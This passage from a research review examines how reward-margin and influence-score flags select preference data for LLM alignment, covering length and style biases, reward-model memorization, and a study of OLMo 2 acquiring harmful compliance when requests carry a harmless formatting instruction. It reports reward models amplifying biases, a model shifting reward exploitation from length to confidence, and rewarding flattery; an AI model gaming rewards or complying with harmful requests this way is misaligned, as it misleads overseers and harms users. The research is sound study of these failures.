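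Stronger evidence comes from models of different sizes. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models on increasing shares of the Argilla data, starting with the easiest comparisons. The model with 3 billion parameters did best with 64% of the data, and the one with 14 billion did best with 81%. Model size doesn't change whether a label is wrong, so the comparisons between those two cutoffs were probably hard for the small model and useful to the large one. Another possible explanation is that the larger model ranks comparisons more accurately. If 15% of the labels were wrong, a good ranking would put most of them in the last fifth of the data, while a poor one would spread them more widely and require an earlier cutoff.

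Dropping the hard half of the comparisons improved the quality of conversation but lowered scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Mistral scored 30.4% on this test after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Training on 60% of the data instead of 50% brought the score back to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues explain the drop by noting that many mathematical comparisons are among the hard ones and that the selectively trained model often gave the right answer in the wrong format. The other three models also scored 1 to 6 points lower on GSM8K after Selective DPO than after ordinary DPO.

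### When two margins contradict each other

Other researchers have found that comparisons with small implicit margins are the best training data, which seems to imply the opposite advice. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, trace part of the conflict to the use of two different margins. Some researchers keep comparisons with a large explicit margin, which is the reward margin from a separate reward model. Others keep comparisons with a small implicit margin, because they think the model still has something to learn from them. The first rule keeps comparisons where both margins are large and drops those where both are small, while the second does the opposite.

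Huang and colleagues start from the fact that a perfectly trained model's implicit margin would equal the explicit one, so the gap between the two shows how much the model has left to learn. But measuring the gap by simple subtraction can make a mislabeled comparison look like excellent training data. In one of their examples, a reward model had labeled a wrong answer as chosen, with an explicit margin of 6.2. The language model's implicit margin was −5.5, in favor of the other answer. The resulting gap of 11.7 was nearly seven times the average.

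They therefore drop both signs. Their alignment potential is

$$M_{AP} = |r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)| - |\hat r_\theta(x,y_c)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_r)|$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\hat r_\theta$ the implicit one. The mislabeled comparison now gets 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. A high value requires a reward model that is sure and a language model that is undecided. (Before training, every DPO implicit margin is zero, so Huang and colleagues use the average log-probability per token instead, as SimPO does.)

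Training on the 40% of comparisons with the highest alignment potential, rather than a random 40%, raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points for Llama 3 8B and 6.2 points for Gemma 2 9B. Selecting by either margin alone helped less. In a separate check on the top tenth of the data, GPT-4 agreed with the labels more often when the selection ignored the signs than when it kept them.

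Huang and colleagues also prove that training on the comparisons with the largest gap more than halves the number of steps needed to reach a given error. The proof assumes the true rewards are known and uses the gap with its signs. It therefore supports the version that ranked the mislabeled example so highly, but only when no comparisons are mislabeled.

### What "hard" means in each study

In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues try to separate the effect of difficulty from the factors that usually accompany it. They assume access to an oracle, a reward model whose scores count as true, and call a comparison easy if the oracle's scores for the two answers are far apart. Easier comparisons gave better results for reward models, DPO and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to one prompt against each other. The advantage was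 greatest for small models and persisted when the reward estimates were noisy. Training on the easiest 20% of the data often matched or beat training on the full dataset.

An oracle can't misjudge the answers, so a small gap in this setting means they really are close. The result supports dropping near ties. It provides little evidence about labels that a model strongly contradicts, because a pair with a large oracle gap can have any implicit margin.

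Much of the dispute dissolves once the rules are applied to the same comparisons. The margins below are invented:

| Comparison | Explicit margin | Implicit margin | Low held-out loss | Large explicit margin | Small implicit margin | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and already learned | 5.0 | 4.5 | Keep | Keep | Drop | Drop |
| Clear, model undecided | 5.0 | 0.2 | Borderline | Keep | Keep | Keep |
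| Near tie | 0.2 | 0.1 | Borderline | Drop | Keep | Drop |
| Clear, model contradicts | 5.0 | −4.5 | Drop | Keep | Drop | Drop |

All three rules that use the implicit margin drop the last comparison, whether their supporters recommend easy data or hard data. They differ on comparisons with positive or small margins, which a strict rule would not flag. Only the explicit margin rule keeps the last comparison. Keeping it would be right if the margin came from an oracle, since the label is correct and the model has not yet learned it, but with an ordinary reward model it could be an error like the one Huang and colleagues found.

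These results don't settle which rule is best, because the experiments used different base models, datasets and judges, and kept anywhere from 20 to 81% of the data. Dropping comparisons the model has already learned may help when only 40% of the data can be kept but make little difference at 80%. None of the experiments removed only the strongly contradicted comparisons. Lin and colleagues' filter kept them and still improved the tuned models, so they can't always do much harm.

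### Measuring each comparison's effect

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, come closest to measuring the harm each comparison does. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who studied divided annotators.) They estimate each comparison's influence, which is roughly how much a small training step on it would lower the loss on a separate validation set. A negative influence means the step would raise that loss.

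They computed this for 5,000 UltraFeedback comparisons with two small models, Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B, and split the comparisons into thirds. They then continued training on each third and watched the results on 300 test comparisons:

- With the lowest third, the test loss rose and the average test margin fell below zero.
- With the middle third, the loss fell steadily and the margin grew.
- With the highest third, the loss fell at first and then rose, although the average margin kept growing. The models had become very sure of a few comparisons and worse on many others.

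The finding about the highest third is unexpected, because the method ranks those comparisons as the most helpful. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the validation set, whose labels are also subjective and imperfect. A comparison can score highly by matching that set's quirks. The method would also count an error as helpful if it recurred in both the training and validation labels.

Computing influence for the 5,000 comparisons took about ten hours with the 1-billion-parameter model, so Zhang and colleagues looked for faster substitutes. They used the implicit margin and the loss difference. To compute the loss difference, they train a second copy of the model on the validation set and subtract that copy's loss on a comparison from the current model's loss. If the second copy assigns the label a higher probability than the current model does, the comparison pushes the model in the same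 direction as the validation data. Computing both scores took five minutes in total.

Early in training, influence had a correlation of up to 0.77 with the loss difference and up to 0.67 with the implicit margin. The margin result is the closest to a direct test of margin flags, and as expected, comparisons with low margins tended to raise the validation loss. But by the fifth epoch, the margin's correlation had dropped to 0.06 for the Llama model. Memorization is a likely reason, because the margins were computed on the same data the model was trained on.

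Because the middle third worked best, the selection rule keeps a comparison only if it lies in the middle range on both scores. The developer trains for one epoch to obtain the scores, cuts off both ends and trains again from the start on the remainder, 52 to 64% of the data. The table gives win rates against the starting model on UltraFeedback prompts, as judged by another language model:

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
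|---|---|---|
| All | 77.6% | 61.4% |
| Random 64% | 74.8% | 61.5% |
| 64% selected with an outside reward model | 82.7% | 64.2% |
| Middle 80% by implicit margin | 76.9% | 61.7% |
| Middle 80% by loss difference | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| Middle range on both (64%) | 84.0% | 67.3% |
| Only what that rule drops (36%) | 64.3% | 54.8% |

(The paper's average gain of 13.58% is relative. For Llama, its 11.4% corresponds to about 9 percentage points.)

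Selecting by the implicit margin alone did not help these two models, though it did help three smaller ones. Most of the improvement came from the loss difference, which uses validation data that the margin does not. Using an outside reward model also helped, which suggests that an independent margin identifies poor training data better than the model's own margin does after an epoch of training on the same labels.

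In the last row, models trained only on the dropped comparisons beat their starting point in 11 of the 12 tests that Zhang and colleagues report. But for Llama, adding these comparisons to the selected data lowered the win rate from 84.0% to 77.6%. The dropped comparisons are therefore harmful relative to better data, even though most of them may push the model in a useful direction.

Errors in the validation set had surprisingly little effect on the selection. With 40% of the validation labels flipped, Llama still reached 79.0% and Qwen 63.9%, both above their results with the full data. Either the scores remain useful despite heavy noise, or removing extreme comparisons helps regardless of the direction the validation set gives.

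### How far the two groups overlap

As a rough estimate, suppose margin and influence both follow bell curves with the correlation of 0.67, and a developer flags the 10% of comparisons with the lowest margins. About 83% of the flagged comparisons would be in the lowest third by influence, compared with 33% by chance, but they would make up only a quarter of that third. With the fifth epoch's correlation of 0.06, about 37% of the flagged comparisons would be in the lowest third.

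Flagged comparisons therefore overlap with the ones that harm quality, and the amount of overlap depends on how the developer obtains the margin. Margins taken early in training, from held-out data or from an outside model are reasonable guides to which comparisons are worth less than average. They still miss most of the harmful ones, including those with hopeless prompts and those whose high influence comes from matching the validation set's quirks. They also flag comparisons that a larger model could use or that teach a skill the main test doesn't measure.

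The overlap also varies with the model being trained. Zhang and colleagues found that their rule selected different comparisons for different models, with more agreement within a model family than between families. When Gao and colleagues ordered the data for a 7-billion-parameter model using the losses of a 3-billion-parameter model, the result was slightly worse than when they used the larger model's own losses. A comparison that makes one model worse may therefore be good training data for another, even though a flipped label is an error whichever model trains on it.

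## Where do the comparisons that teach length and style biases fall?

A tuned model can beat its predecessor in most tests and still have an unwanted trait, such as padding its answers or overusing lists. The comparisons that teach the trait don't necessarily lower the model's win rate, and their labels may be correct. Margin flags that catch low-quality training data may therefore miss them.

### Three times chance can still miss most causes

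Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons. A margin cutoff flags 10,000 of them, and 2,000 cause a trait. If the two groups are unrelated, the flagged tenth of the data should contain about a tenth of the causes, or 200. If the developer finds 600 instead, the overlap relative to chance, or lift, is

$$\text{lift} = \frac{600/10{,}000}{2{,}000/100{,}000} = 3$$

A lift of 3 is strong evidence of a connection, but the flags miss 1,400 of the 2,000 causes, or 70%. The other 9,400 flagged comparisons are unrelated to the trait. Deleting everything flagged would remove a tenth of the data and leave most of the causes in place. A lift below 1 would mean that causes are rarer among the flagged comparisons than in the dataset as a whole.

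This calculation assumes that the comparisons causing a bias form a definite group, which is rarely true of a length bias. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that the longer answer won 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, a dataset of human preferences between answers to questions. Training on any of those comparisons can push a reward model toward favoring length, while the others can push it the opposite way. Deleting any fifth of the comparisons in which the longer answer won would make longer and shorter answers win about equally often, so no particular fifth is the cause of the bias.

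### Training again without the flagged comparisons

Overlap counts don't measure how a group of comparisons affects a model. As with quality in the previous section, the developer has to train again without the group, then check whether the trait weakens. The developer also needs a baseline trained with the same number of comparisons deleted at random. A reward model trained on less data may be less accurate, and a language model tuned with it may change less in every respect, so its answers could be shorter no matter which comparisons were missing.

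Both conditions also need several training runs. If average answer length varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 10 tokens, the difference between conditions has a standard error of about 7 tokens with four runs each. A gap of less than about 14 tokens could easily be due to chance.

The developer should also measure more than one trait. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning and subtracted 4 or 8 reward points for every 100 tokens in an answer. The answers became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence, and the model's accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions, though not on multiple-choice ones. Reinforcement learning without the length penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

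Lamparth and colleagues argue that features such as length and confidence often occur together, so a model that can no longer gain reward from one will exploit another. They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can show whether a bias has disappeared or moved to another feature, so a developer has to look at what the tuned model writes. Their experiment changed the reward rather than the training data, but deleting comparisons to reduce one bias could also shift it to another feature.

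Retraining for every candidate group is expensive, but influence scores, which the previous section applied to quality, can also estimate a comparison's effect on a trait. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, compute

$$I(d) = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(d)$$

where $\nabla \ell(d)$ is the gradient of the loss on comparison $d$, $\nabla L_{\text{val}}$ the gradient on a validation set and $H$ the curvature of the training loss. Here a positive score marks a harmful comparison, the reverse of the earlier convention. The choice of validation set determines which trait the score detects. To find length bias, Min and colleagues used 2,629 comparisons in which the chosen answer was both helpful and short.

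Min and colleagues took 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and reversed 6.56% of the labels so that the longer answer won. Influence scores detected these flips better than GPT-4o or several outlier-detection methods did. They also applied the method to the original labels, and people who checked 100 flagged comparisons judged 47 to be mislabeled. That may be only modestly above the usual rate, since Anthropic's researchers disagreed with about 37% of crowd workers' labels in the small sample described earlier. The other 53 labels may well have been correct, but a correct label can also push a model toward longer answers.

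A margin cutoff doesn't use anything like the targeted validation set, so if a reward model already favors length, the cutoff will rarely flag the labels that caused that bias.

### Length on the dataset map

Singhal and colleagues studied this directly, using three datasets whose labels come from different sources. People labeled the comparisons in WebGPT. The labels in Stack, a set of technical questions and answers, come from upvote counts. In RLCD, a set of conversations, a language model wrote the rejected answers after being told, for example, to be unhelpful. The researchers trained reward models based on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and used them to tune language models by reinforcement learning.

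| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 19,600 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Longer answer chosen | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after tuning, in tokens | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The correlations come from sets of eight answers to the same prompt. For the last row, Singhal and colleagues compared rewards before and after tuning among answers of similar length. On WebGPT, these rewards hardly rose, so nearly all of the overall improvement came from writing longer answers. They also tuned models with a reward that depended only on length. In a simulated preference test against the starting models, the length-only models won 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three datasets, compared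 with 58%, 58% and 63% for models tuned with the learned rewards.

Of the three datasets, WebGPT has the labels that favor longer answers least, but its reward model's scores correlate most strongly with length. The size of a dataset's length skew is therefore a poor predictor of how much a reward model will rely on length. That reliance also depends on what else the model can learn, and WebGPT's reward model was the least accurate of the three.

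To see where the length bias came from, Singhal and colleagues trained the reward models for five epochs and averaged each comparison's margin over the last four, leaving out the first because its margins were noisy. Most comparisons had an average margin close to zero, and their margins hardly changed during training, which suggests that the models learned little from most of the data.

They then grouped the comparisons by average margin and checked how often the chosen answer in each group was the longer one. This share rose nearly in proportion to the margin. In the groups with large positive margins, the chosen answer was usually the longer one. In the great majority of comparisons with strongly negative margins, the annotator had picked the shorter answer and the model scored the longer one much higher. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT.

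A cutoff at a strongly negative margin would therefore mostly flag comparisons in which the shorter answer was chosen. Suppose a developer flags the 10,000 lowest-margin comparisons in a dataset of 100,000 with WebGPT's skew, and assume for illustration that the shorter answer was chosen in 80% of them. Only 2,000 of the flagged comparisons would then favor the longer answer, compared with 5,570 expected by chance, a lift of 0.36. Deleting the flagged comparisons or reversing their labels would worsen the skew, raising the share of longer chosen answers from 55.7% to 59.7% or 61.7%, respectively.

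### Cutting parts of the map

Singhal and colleagues also changed the training data in three ways. To balance the data, they deleted comparisons until a given difference in length favored the chosen answer as often as the rejected one. In a second experiment, they kept only about half of the comparisons, selected by average margin. In the third, they added new comparisons that paired an answer to the prompt with an answer to some other prompt and labeled the relevant one as chosen. The table gives the reward model's accuracy, then the correlation between reward and length:

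| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Half, selected by margin | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Unrelated answers added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation on WebGPT, but the reward model was then barely better than chance, so it may have lost its length bias only because it had learned almost nothing. The result on Stack is more convincing. That reward model still predicted 62% of the labels correctly, and the language model tuned with it wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model. A simulated judge preferred them to the standard tuned model's answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, balancing hardly reduced the correlation, so something besides the numerical skew must have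 kept it high, perhaps features such as detail that tend to accompany length.

Selecting comparisons by margin had less effect. On WebGPT the tuned model's answers averaged 141 tokens instead of 230, but the judge preferred them to the standard model's only 44% of the time. On RLCD the answers became slightly longer. Singhal and colleagues describe the comparisons they kept as low-confidence, but it isn't clear which part of the map these came from, because no comparison could satisfy both printed conditions. They don't report the effect of deleting the same number of comparisons at random, so part of the shortening on WebGPT may come from training on half the data.

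When Singhal and colleagues removed the comparisons in the center of the RLCD map and trained on the rest, the new map kept the same shape. They took this as a sign that the few comparisons outside the center are enough to teach the length rule. When they removed the easy comparisons at the top, the remaining margins clustered more tightly around zero, and the map came to resemble the one for WebGPT, where length bias was strongest. They suggest that this cut made the bias worse. Easy comparisons evidently teach things besides length, so a developer can't remove the bias just by deleting them.

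### What a reward model has to memorize

The maps in *A Long Way to Go* use margins computed on the same comparisons the reward model was trained on, so memorization may have hidden some labels that contradict the length rule. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) measured memorization for each comparison in two datasets. PRISM has about 58,000 comparisons of answers from 21 language models, and the English part of Community Alignment has 137,000 comparisons of answers from a single model.

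For each dataset they trained 25 reward models on different subsets of the users. Each comparison was in the training data of 20 models and absent from that of the other five. If $p$ is the probability that a model gives to the recorded label, then

$$\text{counterfactual memorization} = E[p \mid \text{in training}] - E[p \mid \text{held out}]$$

Suppose models trained on a comparison give its label an average probability of 0.9, and models not trained on it give 0.3. The comparison's counterfactual memorization is the difference, 0.6. The two probabilities correspond to margins of about 2.2 and −0.85, so a cutoff at zero would flag the comparison if the developer used held-out margins but not same-data margins. Comparisons with high counterfactual memorization are therefore often ones that only held-out scoring would flag.

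Verhoeven and colleagues plotted the two probabilities against each other and looked for features that distinguish four regions of the map. The middle columns below show what a cutoff at zero would do in each region:

| In training, held out | Same-data flag | Held-out flag | Typical comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | No | No | PRISM: long, neutral answers that fully comply with the request |
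| High, low | No | Yes | PRISM: very brief chosen answers, sometimes a single word |
| Medium, medium | Some | Some | PRISM: answers that take a position on divisive political topics |
| Low, low | Yes | Yes | Community Alignment: differences in formatting |

The top two rows match the length pattern in *A Long Way to Go*. A regression on 84 features of the answers, along with information about the users and conversations, gives a similar result. On PRISM, the length and complexity features contributed 0.36 to predictions about held-out comparisons and 0.15 to predictions about trained ones. On Community Alignment, the figures were 0.20 and 0.10. A reward model relies heavily on length for comparisons it hasn't seen, but less for those it was trained on, because it has memorized many of the exceptions.

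Refusals behaved like short answers on PRISM. The reward models easily learned to prefer answers that comply, and when the annotator had chosen a refusal, they mostly had to memorize the label. Such labels would draw held-out flags, which matters for harmful compliance. (In Community Alignment the answers to a prompt seldom differed in this respect, so the estimates there are unreliable.)

Less intuitively, held-out predictions were markedly worse in both datasets when only the chosen answer adopted the user's framing of a question without challenging it, so the models had to memorize these labels too. The held-out flags would therefore tend to fall on comparisons that reward accepting the user's framing, whereas for length they fall on comparisons that discourage the unwanted behavior. But the three features related to flattery contributed little to the predictions as a group.

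On PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorization was which language model wrote each answer. The reward models learned to recognize the style of models that people usually liked, and they did much worse on held-out comparisons where the annotator preferred an answer from a less popular model. A flag on such a comparison may only mean that a good answer was written in an unpopular style.

Held-out predictions on Community Alignment were also much worse for users with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or in the topics they discussed, but about nine in ten came from a second recruitment wave. Held-out predictions would flag many of these users' labels, and deleting those labels would make the dataset less representative of the people it was meant to include.

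### Clear preferences and large margins

On PRISM, users scored every answer from 1 to 100, so the gap between two scores shows how strongly a user preferred the chosen answer. (This gap is different from the reward margin.) The larger the gap, the higher the probability the models gave the label after training on it. For held-out comparisons, the gap made almost no difference unless it was extreme. The researchers had expected the opposite pattern, with a good reward model memorizing close or controversial comparisons and predicting obvious ones without having seen them.

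Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorization. They suggest that a model can safely lower its total loss by enlarging its margins on comparisons it already gets right. The extra confidence doesn't carry over to new comparisons. A large positive same-data margin may therefore come from repeated training and be weak evidence that the model has learned what made the answer better. This also implies that, on PRISM, a held-out flag is nearly as likely to fall on a strong preference as on a mild one.

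The training loss may explain part of this. On PRISM, the loss included the stated gap, a method that the Llama 2 developers had found to improve accuracy on clearly different answers and reduce it on similar ones. The loss for Community Alignment did not include the gap, and a similar pattern still appeared. But users of that dataset only picked their favorite answer, so the researchers had to estimate the gap from prompts that several people saw.

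### Why flags could make a length bias worse

Together, the two papers suggest that a length bias can come from easy, unflagged comparisons, while the flagged comparisons counteract it. This is an inference, because neither paper tests it by deleting the flagged comparisons, retraining, and comparing the result with random deletion.

The Bradley-Terry loss shows how it could happen even if every label is correct. Suppose a reward model can detect only which answer is longer and adds a bonus of $b$ points for it. Out of 100 WebGPT comparisons, 55.7 push the bonus up with a weight of $\sigma(-b)$ each, and 44.3 push it down with a weight of $\sigma(b)$. The bonus stops changing when the two sides balance:

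$$55.7\,\sigma(-b) = 44.3\,\sigma(b), \qquad b = \log\frac{55.7}{44.3} \approx 0.23$$

Every comparison with a longer chosen answer then has a margin of 0.23, and every other comparison has a margin of −0.23. A cutoff at zero flags all the comparisons that lower the bonus and none that raise it. If the developer deletes them and retrains, nothing limits the bonus any more. Deleting only 10,000 comparisons, as in the earlier example, would raise the bonus from 0.23 to 0.39, and reversing their labels instead would raise it to 0.48.

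Real reward models learn many features at once, so these numbers illustrate only the direction of the effect. Some of the bonus may be justified, because longer answers often contain more information. The bonus becomes unwanted when the reward model also gives it to padding.

### Evidence from newer reward models

Controlled tests can separate padding from useful detail. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, such as length, lists or jargon, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They gave the resulting pairs of answers to four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork's collection of preference data, and asked people to judge 100 pairs for each feature.

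The reward models preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time and the version with a list 89.5% of the time. People liked the lists about as much, so the models' preference for them is hardly a bias. The models' choices differed from people's most often on jargon and vagueness, in more than half of the pairs. Across all the features studied, a feature's presence had an average correlation of 0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

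Bharadwaj and colleagues then examined 2,500 of the training comparisons. When only one answer contained a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The researchers conclude that reward models may amplify small skews in their data.

Some of this amplification comes from the measurement. A skew of 54.4% corresponds to a bonus of only 0.18 points, but a reward model that adds 0.18 points for jargon will score the answer with jargon higher every time if the two answers are otherwise equal. Comparing how often models and annotators choose a feature therefore exaggerates the difference in how strongly they prefer it. The bonus still matters in reinforcement learning, where the language model can get it on every answer.

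Small skews like this also fit the idea that biases come from ordinary comparisons. The answer with jargon won 54.4% of the comparisons that differ in jargon, so deleting about 9 of every 100, all from those it won, would even out the numbers. A reward model that favors jargon will tend to give the comparisons that need deleting positive margins.

To counter these biases, the researchers added comparisons. Where neither answer had the unwanted feature, GPT-4o rewrote the rejected one to include it, which gave the reward model an example of an answer with that feature being rejected. After further training on such examples, the average gap between how often models and people preferred the exaggerated versions fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Conflicts with people's choices fell by 17.1 points for jargon but only 3.4 for length, and they rose from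 12.6% to 17.3% for lists.

If adding comparisons that count against a feature weakens a bias, deleting such comparisons should strengthen it, and margin flags might lead a developer to delete them. But Bharadwaj and colleagues added artificial, unusually clear examples and mixed in ordinary comparisons from another source, so their experiment doesn't show how much the natural comparisons in a dataset contribute to its biases.

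### How far the inference holds

The main weakness of the inference is that a biased reward model could produce the same map of margins whether or not the training comparisons taught it the bias. If a language model already associated length with quality before preference training, a reward model built on it would give negative margins to short chosen answers. The map would then look as it does in *A Long Way to Go*, even if the comparisons had taught the model nothing about length. In that case, balancing the data should leave much of the bias in place, as it did on RLCD. On Stack, balancing removed the correlation and the reward model still worked, which suggests that the bias there came from the training comparisons, so the explanation may differ between datasets.

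The direction of the bias also depends on what annotators were asked to judge. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness data, reward correlated with length at about −0.3, and tuning with that reward model didn't make answers longer. A short refusal is often the safest answer, so on such data the most negative margins might fall on long chosen answers. A developer would have to check which way the data is skewed before deciding what filtering by the flags is likely to remove.

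Both studies of margins used small models by current standards. Singhal and colleagues found that a 13-billion-parameter reward model was only slightly more accurate than their smaller one, but they didn't make a new map with it. Verhoeven and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter model and repeated a reduced version of the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model. The results were strongly correlated, though the researchers draw no conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters. A more capable reward model might recognize a good short answer without memorizing it, and would then be less likely to flag comparisons in which the chosen answer is short.

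The memorization estimates are also noisy, since only five models held out each comparison. The regression explained about a third of the variation in counterfactual memorization, and Verhoeven and colleagues describe its results as associations rather than causes. They also trained for three epochs to make memorization easier to see, although accuracy on new comparisons was best after one. A developer who stops after one epoch would probably find more short chosen answers with negative same-data margins, because the model would have less time to memorize them.

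The retraining test could answer this question for a given dataset. If the inference is right, deleting the comparisons with the most negative margins should make the tuned model's answers longer than deleting the same number at random. Deleting the same number of comparisons that have large positive margins and a longer chosen answer should make the model's answers shorter. If neither deletion changes length more than random deletion does, the bias probably comes from something other than the preference data.

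## Would the flags catch the comparisons that teach harmful compliance or flattery?

For harmful compliance, researchers have run the kind of retraining test that is missing for length. They removed suspect comparisons from a real dataset, retrained the model and compared the result with that of removing comparisons at random. They didn't pick the suspects by reward margin, so the experiment shows which comparisons taught harmful compliance but not whether margin flags would have found them.

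### A trait nobody planted

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied OLMo 2, a language model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. The developers first trained it to imitate good answers, then tuned it with DPO on 378,341 comparisons. To build each comparison, they collected answers to a prompt from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them against a rubric. They used the highest-graded answer as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest.

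Before DPO, the 7-billion-parameter version refused nearly all harmful requests. After DPO, it still refused them when they came alone, but it sometimes complied when the request ended with a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. Xiao and Aranguri sampled 100 answers to each of 120 such prompts, and a language model judged 7.63% of the answers harmful. A person who checked 500 of the model's judgments agreed with 91% of them. The 32-billion-parameter version complied about 25% of the time. Standard safety tests usually present harmful requests without such additions, so they would miss this behavior.

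To find the comparisons responsible, Xiao and Aranguri used activations, the numbers with which each layer of a model represents a text. Their ranking takes four steps:

1. Collect 150 prompts on which the tuned model sometimes gave a harmful answer and the earlier model did not.
2. Feed a harmful and a harmless answer to each prompt through the earlier model. Average the activations at one layer over each answer's tokens, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The mean of the 150 differences is a direction $v$ that stands for the trait.
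3. For every comparison $d$ in the training data, subtract the rejected answer's average activations from the chosen answer's in the same way, which gives $v_d$.
4. Rank the comparisons by the cosine similarity of the two directions:

$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{v \cdot v_d}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert v_d \rVert}$$

A high score means learning to prefer the chosen answer should push the model toward the trait. To check the direction, Xiao and Aranguri added a multiple of $v$ to the earlier model's activations as it generated answers. The rate of harmful answers rose from 0 to 29% on requests with a formatting instruction and hardly changed on requests without one.

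They then removed the top-ranked comparisons, or swapped their chosen and rejected answers, and repeated the DPO training from the same starting point. For comparison, they also ranked the data by gradients (a cheaper relative of the influence scores described earlier) and by how much more toxic a language model judged the chosen answer to be. The table gives the rate of harmful answers, which was 7.63% with the original data:

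| Ranking | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 3,000 swapped | 12,000 swapped | 30,000 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 7.68% | 5.16% | 4.96% |
| Activations | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 6.38% | 6.33% | 1.66% |
| Gradients | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 6.71% | 2.57% | 2.51% |
| Toxicity judge | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 6.89% | 4.63% | 3.73% |

The random row shows how much the rate varies for reasons unrelated to the ranking. The three random removals differ by 1.5 points, and removing 12,000 random comparisons gave a higher rate than removing 30,000. The printed error ranges, about half a point or less, don't include this variation between training runs. A gap of less than a point between two methods, such as 2.86% against 3.61%, is therefore weak evidence that one works better. The gap between 2.86% and 6.67% is much too large for this variation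 to explain, so the top-ranked comparisons did help cause the trait.

Part of the reduction in harmful answers from swapping labels doesn't depend on which labels are swapped. Xiao and Aranguri report that targeted swaps reduced the rate of harmful answers by 78% from the original 7.63%, but swapping 30,000 random labels also reduced it, to 4.96%. Random swaps on that scale reverse 8% of all labels, which should weaken most of what the model learns from the data. Targeted swaps led to 67% fewer harmful answers than random swaps, and targeted removal led to 57% fewer than random removal. Random and targeted swaps also had similar side effects. Both lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, from 72.5% to about 68%, while removal left it unchanged.

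Removing whole sources reduced the rate the most. Some of the 20 models had written unusually many of the chosen answers in the top 3,000. Removing every comparison with an answer from the four most over-represented models reduced the rate to 2.33%, or to 1.17% when a variant of the activation method picked the four. But those four models wrote the chosen answer in about a quarter of the dataset's comparisons, before counting their rejected answers, and Xiao and Aranguri don't report the effect of removing that many comparisons at random.

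### Wrong labels, or a different policy?

Xiao and Aranguri read the top-ranked comparisons and found that the prompt consistently asks for something harmful, the chosen answer complies and the rejected one refuses. They call these comparisons mislabeled. Disagreement between annotators can't explain the labels, because GPT-4o graded all the answers against one rubric. More likely, the rubric gave a fluent, complete answer more credit than a refusal, even when refusing was right. If so, the fault lies in the rubric, and GPT-4o may have applied it as written.

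Not every such label is clearly wrong. In one high-scoring comparison, a user asks for a medieval British insult aimed at "tobi". The chosen answer calls Toby "dumber than a turnip", and the rejected one declines to help. Many people would agree with GPT-4o, yet learning from this comparison pushes the model in nearly the same direction as learning to comply with a dangerous request.

This complicates cleaning, because preference training also has to teach the model when not to refuse. On XSTest, which measures how often a model refuses safe requests, the refusal rate fell from 14.4% before DPO to 6.8% after. Removing the 30,000 comparisons ranked highest by activations raised the rate to 9.2%, but removing 30,000 at random raised it to 8.8%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that targeted removal made the model more reluctant to answer.

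### Would a margin have flagged these comparisons?

Xiao and Aranguri tested five rankings, including variants of the activation method and the toxicity judge. None used a reward margin, so we can only infer how one would have performed.

The mathematics of reward models gives a starting point. A reward model typically computes its score as a weighted sum of activations from its last layer, so with weights $w$ and activations $h_c$ and $h_r$ for the chosen and rejected answers, the margin is

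$$m = w \cdot (h_c - h_r)$$

Like the reward margin, the activation ranking starts from the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, but it measures that difference along the direction of the trait instead of the direction of reward. Comparisons that teach the trait will tend to have negative margins if the reward model penalizes it, but positive margins if the reward model favors it, in which case a cutoff will miss them. Whether the flags catch these comparisons therefore depends on whether the reward model itself prefers compliance, though the parallel is inexact because the two methods use different models and layers.

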